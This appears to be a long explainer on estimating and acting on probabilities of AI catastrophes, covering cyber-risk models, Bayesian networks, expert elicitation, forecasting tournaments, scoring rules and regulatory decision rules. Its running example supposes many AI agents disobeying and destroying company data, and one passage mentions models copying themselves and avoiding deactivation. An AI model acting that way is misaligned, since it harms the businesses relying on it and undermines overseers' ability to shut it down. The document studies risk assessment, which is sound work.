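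The evidence is real but indirect. For instance, the failure rate of backups shows how well companies recover, not how often criminals manage to encrypt their files. The team used judgement to turn such facts into probabilities, which one cybersecurity expert reviewed. The count of ten gangs also comes from a chain of estimates. The team started with about 700 criminal affiliates of ransomware services and estimated how many are the right size, choose such victims, both steal and encrypt files, and break in this way. The estimate ranges from one gang to 40.

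The team used two benchmarks of hacking skill to add AI to the models. Nine experts estimated its effect on the ransomware attacks, and a language model playing five kinds of expert estimated its effect in the other scenarios. The best AI of October 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. Expected losses were also significantly higher in the models if AI could solve every task in the benchmarks, and that estimate is probably the better guide a year later.

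Expected losses fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts suggested that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which left out the largest losses and lowered the average. That part of the fall comes from a flaw in the method and is not evidence that AI reduces the harm from espionage. When humans and the language model estimated the same scenario, their probabilities for individual steps differed by only 6% on average. But the humans expected far more attackers and damage, and the increase in total risk they estimated was sometimes more than ten times as large as the model's.

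Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and they don't model how defenders would respond. They acknowledge a deeper limitation for unprecedented hazards, which is that the method scales up a baseline and a new kind of attack has none. If no amateur hacker has ever attacked a uranium-processing plant, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying zero by any effect of AI still gives zero. They say wholly novel threats need a different approach.

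The example hazard has no baseline either, so only the division into steps can be applied to it. Tests can show how often agents disobey, company records can show what the agents have access to, and past outages can show how quickly businesses recover. No such source covers thousands of companies losing control of their agents on the same day, so the estimate for that step has to come mostly from judgement.

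### Bayesian networks and risk thresholds

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities that specify how each variable depends on those pointing to it. In the five-step example, the hidden fault would be one variable with arrows to all five steps. Given evidence about any variable, an algorithm updates the probabilities of the others. This is the calculation that raised the probability of the fault from 10% to 55%.

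Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using these networks to judge when an AI model makes cyber risk intolerable. They would break a threshold into variables, such as the quality of the malicious code a model can produce, and estimate the probabilities from safety tests, attack records and expert opinion. An expert's estimate is treated as a small set of data. If she puts an attack's chance of success at 10%, and her confidence is equivalent to having seen 20 cases, her estimate counts as two successes in 20. If three of the next ten real attacks succeed, the estimate becomes five in 30, or about 17%. Laplace's two imaginary years are combined with real data in the same way.

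They prefer a network to a fault tree, which is hard to update because its structure is fixed. But a network also goes out of date unless someone keeps adding evidence and revising its structure. They don't propose their own threshold for intolerable risk, since that is a social question rather than a statistical one.

Jackson and colleagues compare this threshold method with SaferAI's in a review of the field that draws on a workshop with 22 experts. SaferAI follows particular attacks step by step to estimate an annual loss in dollars, while the threshold method maps the wider system, including its defences, to estimate the probability of crossing a threshold. The difference is partly one of emphasis, because SaferAI also captures some of the dependence between steps by using Bayesian networks in which a benchmark score influences them.

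Richer networks are harder to fill in. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 separate probabilities, and nobody has data for most of them. Standard networks also can't contain loops, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other. Participants in the workshop doubted that more detail was worth having when there is so little evidence, and many favoured building several simple models and comparing them.

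For unprecedented hazards, it seems better to check whether models with different assumptions recommend the same precautions, since nobody can test the models against catastrophes that haven't happened. Two assessors who disagree by a factor of 100 about the example hazard might still agree that limiting what agents can delete would help more than another test for disobedience.

### Missing branches

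Every tree and network leaves something out, and people are bad at noticing what. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed this in 1978 with a fault tree of reasons why a car won't start. Its branches were the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine trouble, vandalism and "all other problems". People who saw the full tree attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems".

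Another group saw a tree without the starting system, ignition and vandalism branches. The first group had attributed 39% of failures to those three branches, so the second group should have put 46.8% under "all other problems", but they put 14%. A third group, whose tree lacked the battery, fuel system and engine, should have put 61.1% there but put 22.7%. Experienced mechanics were also insensitive to the missing branches. Splitting one branch into two made people attribute more of the failures to it.

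In the experiment, the shares had to add up to 100%, so people mostly gave the missing causes' share to the visible ones. A risk model has no fixed total, so leaving out a route to harm makes its estimate too low. For this reason, participants in the workshop suggested that many current AI risk models may give only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound is good enough for choosing which precautions to take first, but not for declaring a system safe.

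Considering more scenarios helps up to a point. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps step-by-step paths for six kinds of AI catastrophe without assigning probabilities. Chin also warns that in tightly connected systems, small failures can combine into a disaster even when each component seems to be working as intended. A list of separate paths will tend to miss such combinations. The splitting effect can also make a risk look too large, because a hazard described in many branches can seem more likely than an equally dangerous one described in a single line.

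### When the model itself is wrong

A risk model can include every route anyone has thought of and still rest on a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for taking this into account:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Here X is the disaster and A is the claim that the argument about its probability is sound. P(X|A) is the figure the argument produces, and P(X|not A) is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. Most risk assessments report only P(X|A).

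Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is one in 1,000. The case where the argument is sound contributes about one in a million to the overall risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes ten in a million. The overall risk is therefore about 11 in a million, and making the original calculation more precise would hardly change it.

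A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. American scientists expected the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield about six megatons. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would play no significant part in the reaction, but it did, and the explosion reached 15 megatons. AI risk models rest on much less settled science than that calculation did.

The hard part is estimating P(X|not A), because the assessor can't learn the actual risk from a flawed argument. She has to get that number from another source, such as a broad reference class or a simpler model. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that her five-step model is badly wrong, and that the risk would then be one in 100, her estimate for the example hazard rises from one in 100,000 to about one in 1,000. Someone who gives the same 10% chance but thinks the risk would then be one in 10,000 gets about one in 53,000.

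The correction can also lower an estimate. If an argument gives a 50% chance of catastrophe, but there is a 40% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be tiny, the overall risk is about 30%. The formula moves extreme estimates, high or low, towards whatever the assessor would believe without the argument.

A second argument can reduce the problem if it reaches the same conclusion in a different way. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, both will be flawed in only 1 in 10,000 cases. Two models of the example hazard don't meet that condition if both assume companies will notice the damage within an hour.

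## Asking experts and forecasters for a probability

When there are no data on a step in a risk model, assessors usually ask experts or forecasters for its probability. The formal procedure for doing this is called elicitation. It should be more reliable than a quick poll because the organisers define the event precisely, ask for reasons and let everyone revise their answers.

### How elicitation works

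Defining the event can take a long time. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, an economist who helped run a large forecasting tournament on extreme risks, said his team spent about six months on definitions. Earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered everything from annoyance to human extinction, so nobody could compare them. Anyone asking about the example hazard would have to decide whether two versions of a model count as one, whether "at the same time" means an hour or a week, and whether lost sales count towards the $100 billion.

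Participants often write down their own estimates before discussing them, so that a confident speaker doesn't sway the group. In the Delphi method, which researchers recently used to rank 24 AI risks, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and read each other's reasons between rounds. According to *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, in the trade publication IDM, the method suits fields with little hard data and reduces the pressure to conform.

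The organisers then have to combine the answers. Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of the example hazard at one in 100,000, one in 10,000, one in 1,000, one in 1,000 and one in 20. The median is one in 1,000, which gives an expected loss of $100 million a year. The mean is about 1%, which gives $1 billion, nearly all of it from the one-in-20 answer. Using the median stops one extreme answer from dominating, but it also hides that answer, and the expert who gave it may know something the others don't.

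Even specialists struggle to turn what they know into numbers. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a team that needed thousands of probabilities from doctors for a model of oesophageal cancer. The doctors felt uncomfortable marking their answers on a line from 0 to 1, and tended to space the marks so that they looked neat. Asking them to picture 100 patients with the same characteristics didn't work well either, because the disease is rare in the Netherlands and they had never seen that many. Having them choose between lotteries took too long. The team eventually used a scale with both words and numbers. These doctors could at least draw on patients they had seen, whereas nobody has seen a case of the example hazard.

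Karger still asks for probabilities because people who make decisions already rely on forecasts, usually without stating them. A legislator who ignores a danger has in effect judged it to be small. Published estimates would let her say whether hers is higher or lower, and why. But Karger also warns that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". Most of the evidence about good forecasting comes from questions where the true probability was between 20% and 80%.

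### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. The others were experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks.

Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams, initially with people from their own group and later with people from the other one, and finally read another team's reasoning. The organisers offered money for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy. They couldn't wait until 2100 to pay for long-run forecasts, so on those questions they rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers, a method called reciprocal scoring.

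These were the median estimates for AI. A catastrophe means that more than 10% of people die within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
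| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The AI experts' median probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters' for 2100 and 200 times theirs for 2030. Members of each group also disagreed widely with one another. Among the AI experts, a quarter put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter at 0.25% or less.

The two groups also disagreed about the total risk from all causes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* puts the median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 at 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. The groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases too, which suggests that part of the disagreement was about how fragile the world is. Participants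 who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates for every source of risk.

Despite this gap, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide another $10,000 among efforts to prevent different extreme risks. They did the same with the time of 100 new researchers. Someone who thinks a risk is small may still think it deserves more money if very few people are working on it.

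### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. They find this less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that supported what they already thought, with little fear that events would soon embarrass them, than if they were weighing the evidence methodically. The participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were.

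In a discussion of the results, participants offered more mundane explanations. Some complained that the debate took place in slow comment threads, and one, whose team was about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback. Another wondered whether team loyalties had made people stubborn.

Who took part may also have affected the gap. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Around 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The briefing material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were 5%, so participants may have stayed near that number. The 3% figure is the median estimate of 29 AI experts who agreed to take part in a long tournament, and AI researchers in general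 might give a different one.

The institute then tested whether better discussion would help. It brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI risk, and Karger estimates they each spent 50 to 100 hours on the problem. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Karger thinks the two sides understood each other's arguments by the end and still disagreed.

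They also looked for events before 2030 that would bring them closer together. Learning the answer to the best question they found would close, on average, only about one percentage point of an initial gap of about 25 points. But the sceptics would raise their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, if an independent evaluator such as METR concluded that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. The sceptics expected little movement only because they gave that finding a 1% chance.

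Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. When Karger's team asked about the next 1,000 years and included outcomes less severe than extinction, the concerned group put the risk at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. That difference is small for someone deciding whether to fund safety research at all, but the disagreement about timing matters more if the decision is whether the work has to be finished by 2030.

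### How accurate the short-run forecasts were

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
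|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

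Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. This is a reason for caution in using such scores for unprecedented hazards, because a rule that always predicts no disaster will score very well until a disaster happens.

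The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run estimates to trust, but it found almost no correlation between the two. The most accurate quarter of participants didn't give consistently higher or lower probabilities of extinction than the least accurate quarter, so the results don't show whether 3% or 0.38% is closer to the truth.

People who underestimated AI's abilities did not necessarily underestimate its dangers, because a forecast of catastrophe also depends on how likely capable AI is to cause a disaster, and they may have overestimated that. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that human-level or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070, their median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1%, still only a third of the AI experts' original figure. Different expectations about the pace of AI progress therefore explain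 part of the gap between the groups. The rest comes from different views about what capable AI would do and whether people could stop it.

The example hazard shows why one judgement may not follow from the other. As agents improve, more companies will give them access to valuable systems, which raises the risk. But better agents may also make fewer mistakes and help companies notice and repair damage. A benchmark score is little help in predicting which effect will be larger.

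### The expert panel's estimates in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey from April and May 2026 that repeated a question from nine months earlier about AI's effect on society by 2040. Both experts and superforecasters gave higher answers than before, and the superforecasters' answers rose more.

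AI was still progressing faster than some of their forecasts. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already reported a model that could do this on 3.1-hour tasks.

The panel's newest estimates of major harm come from a survey conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public said 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2035. They most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure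 or from cyberattacks.

If the experts' 62% were spread evenly over the period, it would mean about a 4% chance a year. That figure covers a broader set of events than the example hazard. Both use the figure of $100 billion, but the experts' question also counts any event that kills 50 people, and a single air crash could do that while costing far less. The question also covers accidents, weapons and deliberate attacks. If one in 40 of these events were the example hazard, its yearly chance would be about one in 1,000, but the panel didn't estimate that fraction.

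The panel estimated the chance of a global catastrophe, again defined as the death of more than 10% of people within five years. It gave separate estimates for slow progress up to 2030, in which AI is only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe under slow progress at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Under rapid progress, the figures for the same years were 1%, 5% and 10%.

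Forecasters on both sides agreed that rapid progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach that size, and some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with about 30% in the slow scenario.

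The drop from 12% in the tournament to 10% or 2% here doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, because the people were different and the tournament didn't ask its participants to assume a particular speed of progress. The panel's next survey, in June and July 2026, dealt with benefits, so it produced no new catastrophe figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports, for example, that experts expected 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 under rapid progress and 1.65 million under slow progress. A government that slowed AI to avoid the higher catastrophe risk would have to consider the additional deaths.

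Small details in a question's wording can change what the answers measure. One early panel question asked what share of the panel would later agree that a given scenario had come about. The first report presented the answers as the probability of the scenario. But if everyone is sure that 30% of panellists will choose a scenario, that doesn't give it a 30% chance of being the majority's choice. According to readers' comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute revised the report after readers pointed out the error.

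### How the format changes small probabilities

The wording of the question matters most when the probability is tiny. The institute surveyed members of the public alongside the tournament and asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100. One group gave a median of 5%. Another group saw examples of very unlikely events and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their median was less than one in ten million, roughly a million times lower.

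That difference comes from the answer format, not from new evidence about extinction. When people answer in percentages, they probably treat 1% as the smallest natural answer, so people who mean "very unlikely" end up near it. The public's median for extinction through nuclear war was 1% by 2030 and also 1% by 2050, as though another 20 years added no risk. With "1 in X", people can make X as large as they like, and the examples encourage large values.

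The survey changed the format and the examples together, so it can't show which mattered more. In an online discussion, one commenter suspected it was the examples, while another suspected the format because people mostly see odds used for lotteries and percentages used for elections. Another survey could settle this by giving one group percentages with very unlikely examples and another group odds with ordinary ones.

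An employee of the institute thought that the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible than the public, because most experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect is so large that even a weak version would matter. If asking for odds lowered the AI experts' estimates only tenfold, their 3% would become 0.3%, less than the superforecasters' figure.

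Readers can misinterpret small probabilities too. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns against comparing chances such as one in 500 and one in 700, because some people see the larger number and think the second risk is greater. It recommends expressing probabilities below 1% as expected frequencies, such as 2 in every 1,000, and giving the same figure in more than one format. An organiser collecting estimates could likewise ask for the yearly chance of the example hazard both as a percentage and in the form "1 in X", then show people any contradiction between their answers before they submit a final one.

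### Described and experienced risks

People also react differently to a rare event depending on how they learned about it. The psychologists Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev showed this in 2004. Some students in their experiment read the exact probabilities of two gambles. Others had to discover them by pressing buttons on a screen. Each press showed one possible result, and the students could stop whenever they felt ready to choose.

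In one problem, the students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the description, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by sampling. The readers behaved as if the large loss were more likely than 10%, and the samplers as if it were less likely.

Much of this happened because the students typically looked at only about seven results from each gamble, and seven draws will miss a 10% event almost half the time. In 2018 Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig combined data from many later experiments, with more than 6,000 participants and 70,000 choices. They confirmed the gap and found that small samples were its main cause. Some of it remained even when people saw enough results to learn the true probabilities, and its size depended on the kind of gamble.

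A sensible person who reads a detailed account of thousands of agents destroying company data may give the example hazard too much weight, like the students who read about the large loss. An equally sensible engineer who has used agents every day for two years without a disaster may give it too little, like those who sampled. The comparison is limited because the experiments measured choices between gambles with known probabilities, and nobody knows the probability of the example hazard. Still, an organiser who recruits only people who write scenarios, or only people who run the systems, should expect the answers to be biased in one direction.

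### Whether a track record can expose inflated estimates

Because estimates can be distorted in so many ways, it would help to know which forecasters judge rare events well. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasters' track records can't show this, since a forecaster could exaggerate tiny risks enormously and still have an excellent score.

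Organisers score forecasts by comparing them with what happened. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Both reward calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, but forecasts of rare events usually have little effect on either score. For example, a writer on the blog Planned Obsolescence gave a 0.5% chance that people would permanently lose control of some AI systems during 2026. If that doesn't happen, the forecast will lower the writer's logarithmic score by 0.005 points compared with a forecast of zero. Saying 60% instead of 70% about an ordinary event that does happen lowers the score by 0.15 points, 30 times as much.

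Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does too, except that she reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so F and G give different answers to only one question in 100.

On those questions, F's average advantage on the logarithmic score is about 0.0025 points. Over all questions it is a hundredth of that, or 0.000025. Luck makes individual scores vary by about 0.3 points, more than 10,000 times as much, and the number of questions needed to detect a difference grows with the square of that ratio. An organiser would need on the order of 100 million forecasts from each forecaster to have a 95% chance of F outscoring G, or a trillion with the Brier score.

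The arithmetic is right, but two of its assumptions make G unusually hard to catch. One is that true probabilities are spread evenly, so that 99% of the questions are useless for telling F and G apart. The other is that F and G answer different sets of questions. If they answer the same ones, much of the luck affects both and cancels out. Repeating the calculation without these assumptions gives very different numbers:

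| Questions | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions for F and G, probabilities from 0 to 100% | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
| Same questions for both, probabilities from 0 to 100% | about 110,000 | about 80,000 |
| Same questions for both, probabilities from 0 to 1% | about 1,100 | about 800 |

A thousand questions is still far more than the 172 in the tournament, but an institute could ask that many over several years, and it would need fewer to detect a large exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance. If she is right, about three of them should happen, and by the rule of three there is only about a 5% chance that none will. If the true probabilities are closer to one in 10,000, probably none will happen, and the institute will have good evidence that her estimates are too high.

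It's possible to detect people who habitually say 1% when they should say something much smaller. It's much harder to confirm that someone is right to say one in a million, because that would take about three million questions. The events would also have to be independent, but a single financial crash could make dozens of rare events happen together.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object that a good record on rare floods, bankruptcies and coups may not carry over to AI, and asking more questions won't remove this objection. They describe a forecaster who is excellent at elections and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Her record is no reason to believe her. The objection seems decisive for extinction, since no set of resolved questions closely resembles it. For the example hazard, an organiser could at least ask about rare events with a similar structure, such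 as a faulty update that disables a million machines or an outage that affects three cloud providers in one week.

### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to suspect that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. In some circles, a high estimate signals commitment to the cause. Averaging many forecasts doesn't remove a bias that most of the forecasters share.

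They add that scoring rules push estimates upwards, and wrongly conclude that an unsure forecaster should report the high end of her range, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero to something that then happens. The rule rewards reporting the mean. If she thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, her best answer is about 0.5%. That is the correct probability given her uncertainty, and the one she should use to calculate an expected loss.

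People who work on forecasting have replied that refusing to give numbers doesn't avoid the problem, because calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, only a vaguer one. When 23 NATO officers put numbers on phrases such as "probably" and "unlikely", their answers varied widely. Still, an example from Narayanan and Kapoor shows that numbers don't remove all the vagueness. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, about a thousand times higher than what Narayanan and Kapoor would call optimistic. But because she gave a number, they could see how far they disagreed with her.

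Another reply is that forecasts can be useful without a clear reference class. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion. Press reports at the time disagreed about whether Russia would invade. This is one success, chosen afterwards, and the forecasters could follow Russian troop movements in the news. It supports using forecasts for AI events that develop over months and leave visible traces, as the example hazard might, but it doesn't show that anyone can estimate the probability of extinction in 2100.

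Narayanan and Kapoor accept some of this. They support forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, where forecasters can build a track record, and they don't object to forecasts of extinction as academic work.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that if nobody can show that the risk is 10%, nobody can show that it's one in a million either. Their claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event, with no track record behind it. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether such policies should also help if the risk is high.

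Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on people who cite high estimates, because those people want to limit what others may do. Their essay leaves possible underestimates out of scope. Placing the burden of proof on them may be fair when deciding whether a state can restrict people's freedom, but it is no reason to think the true probability is low.

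## Deciding how to act when the probability is disputed

People who agree on the probability of a disaster can still disagree about what to do, because they may use different rules for turning a probability into a decision. When they also dispute the probability, the choice of rule can matter as much as the estimate.

Suppose regulators are considering requiring companies to keep offline backups and limit what their AI agents can delete. This would cost $500 million a year and halve the annual chance of the example hazard, in which many agents built on one model cause $100 billion in damage. Four advisers put that chance at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 5% a year.

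### Expected value and the break-even chance

To find an expected value, the regulator multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If the chance is p, halving it saves an average of p × $50 billion a year. The measure therefore pays for itself if p is above 1%.

| Annual chance | Average damage avoided | Net result of the measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $5 million | −$495 million |
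| 0.1% | $50 million | −$450 million |
| 1% | $500 million | 0 |
| 5% | $2.5 billion | +$2 billion |

A regulator who finds all four advisers equally credible should use the mean of their estimates, which is about 1.5%, and adopt the measure. But most of that mean comes from the adviser who said 5%. If she gives him a weight of 10% instead of 25% and divides the rest equally among the other three, the mean falls to about 0.8% and she should reject it.

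The decision-maker may not need an exact probability. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) recommends break-even analysis, which means checking only whether the benefits exceed the costs across the credible range. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, it should go ahead even if nobody can say where in that range they fall. The estimates for the example hazard lie on both sides of the 1% break-even point, so this method can't settle whether to adopt the measure, but it reduces what the advisers need to argue about. Those who said 0.01% and 0.1% should both oppose the measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel implied about a 4% yearly chance for a broader set of AI disasters, so the measure would be worth its cost if the example hazard made up at least a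 quarter of those disasters.

The threshold also depends on how well the measure works. If it cut the chance by a tenth instead of a half, the break-even point would rise from 1% to 5%. A reader's comment on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* explains why such effects are hard to estimate for AI. There is no obvious "no precautions" case to compare against, as there is with an asteroid that nobody deflects, because developers make their systems more controllable anyway to sell them.

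Many critics reject expected value because they think nobody has a probability to put into it. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can assign probabilities to the outcomes, from uncertainty, where they know the outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. Milton Friedman thought the distinction was invalid because we can treat people as if they assign a probability to everything. By that reasoning, a regulator who rejects the measure is acting as if the chance were below 1%.

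Sunstein answers that someone could also infer probabilities from his two Labradors' choices about cars and strangers, but that doesn't mean the dogs know the odds. He is right that an implied probability isn't evidence. But he also thinks that complete uncertainty is rare in regulation and that officials can usually give at least a range. That seems true of the example hazard, where the range is wide but few people would put the chance at 50% a year.

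### Minimax regret

Another approach is minimax regret, which Steel describes in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* as choosing the action that minimises the largest shortfall from the best that could have been achieved.

If the regulator adopts the measure and the chance is really 0.01%, she has wasted $495 million a year. If she rejects it and the chance is really 5%, she has given up $2 billion a year. The second regret is larger, so she should adopt the measure, and she doesn't have to decide which adviser is most likely to be right.

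This also means the rule ignores every estimate between the highest and the lowest. For this measure, it amounts to adding those two estimates and acting if they total more than 2%. If the highest estimate were 1.5%, she would reject the measure, and if it were 2.5%, she would adopt it, even if a hundred other advisers all said 0.1%. Anyone who wants the measure therefore has a reason to find one alarming forecaster. Defenders of the rule can reply that only estimates backed by a reasoned case should count, but then most of the argument is about which estimates to admit.

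More strangely, adding a bad option can change which of the others is chosen. Suppose an industry group proposes giving agents more access instead, which would earn companies $2 billion a year but double the chance of disaster. At 5%, this would be a terrible option. At 0.01%, it would be the best one, and adopting the safety measure would fall about $2.5 billion short of it. Doing nothing would fall at most $2 billion short of the best option under any estimate, so the regulator should now do nothing, even though her information about the hazard hasn't changed.

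Some defenders accept this result because a missed opportunity is a real loss, and the proposal revealed one. That is reasonable if regulators were seriously considering the proposal. Otherwise, accepting the result lets lobbyists change the answer by adding options.

### Precaution limited to catastrophes

Under a precautionary principle, regulators should act against a serious threat before scientists have proved it. Steel describes a common dilemma for such principles. A weak version holds only that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, which hardly anyone denies. A strong version requires precautions against every plausible serious harm, but precautions can cause serious harm too. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, concludes that trying to be cautious about everything rules out every option, including doing nothing.

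One response is to reserve precaution for catastrophes. The usual rule is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher John Rawls thought it suited situations in which people can't assign probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum it guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives. Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threat must be realistic.

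Applied literally, maximin oddly favors doing nothing. The disaster can still happen after the regulator adopts the measure, and she will then have lost $100.5 billion instead of $100 billion. Maximin suits precautions that rule out a catastrophe, but this measure only makes one less likely. She could instead compare the worst expected cost across the four estimates, which is $5 billion a year without the measure and $3 billion with it. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) lists this version of maximin, known as Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin), among the conservative rules for choosing under uncertainty.

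The main objection to maximin is that it ignores what people give up. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) imagines a society facing 1,000 catastrophes of unknown probability. The society could spend everything it has on the first few and have nothing left for harms that are 90% likely. Regulators who spent $500 million a year on each of 200 imaginable disasters like the example hazard would spend $100 billion a year, as much as one of the disasters would cost. Sunstein calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, though he thinks it attractive under a few conditions.

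Sunstein's narrower proposal is to ask how much worse the worst case is than the other outcomes, and how much people lose by avoiding it. Officials can often answer both questions roughly without any probabilities. Critics call this trivial because everyone would pay a dollar to avoid a possible catastrophe. They are right about a dollar, but the cost of real measures falls between trivial and prohibitive, and Sunstein admits that no simple rule works for these and someone has to use judgement. The measure in the example costs 0.5% of the damage it is meant to prevent, which is a reason to adopt it but not a decisive one.

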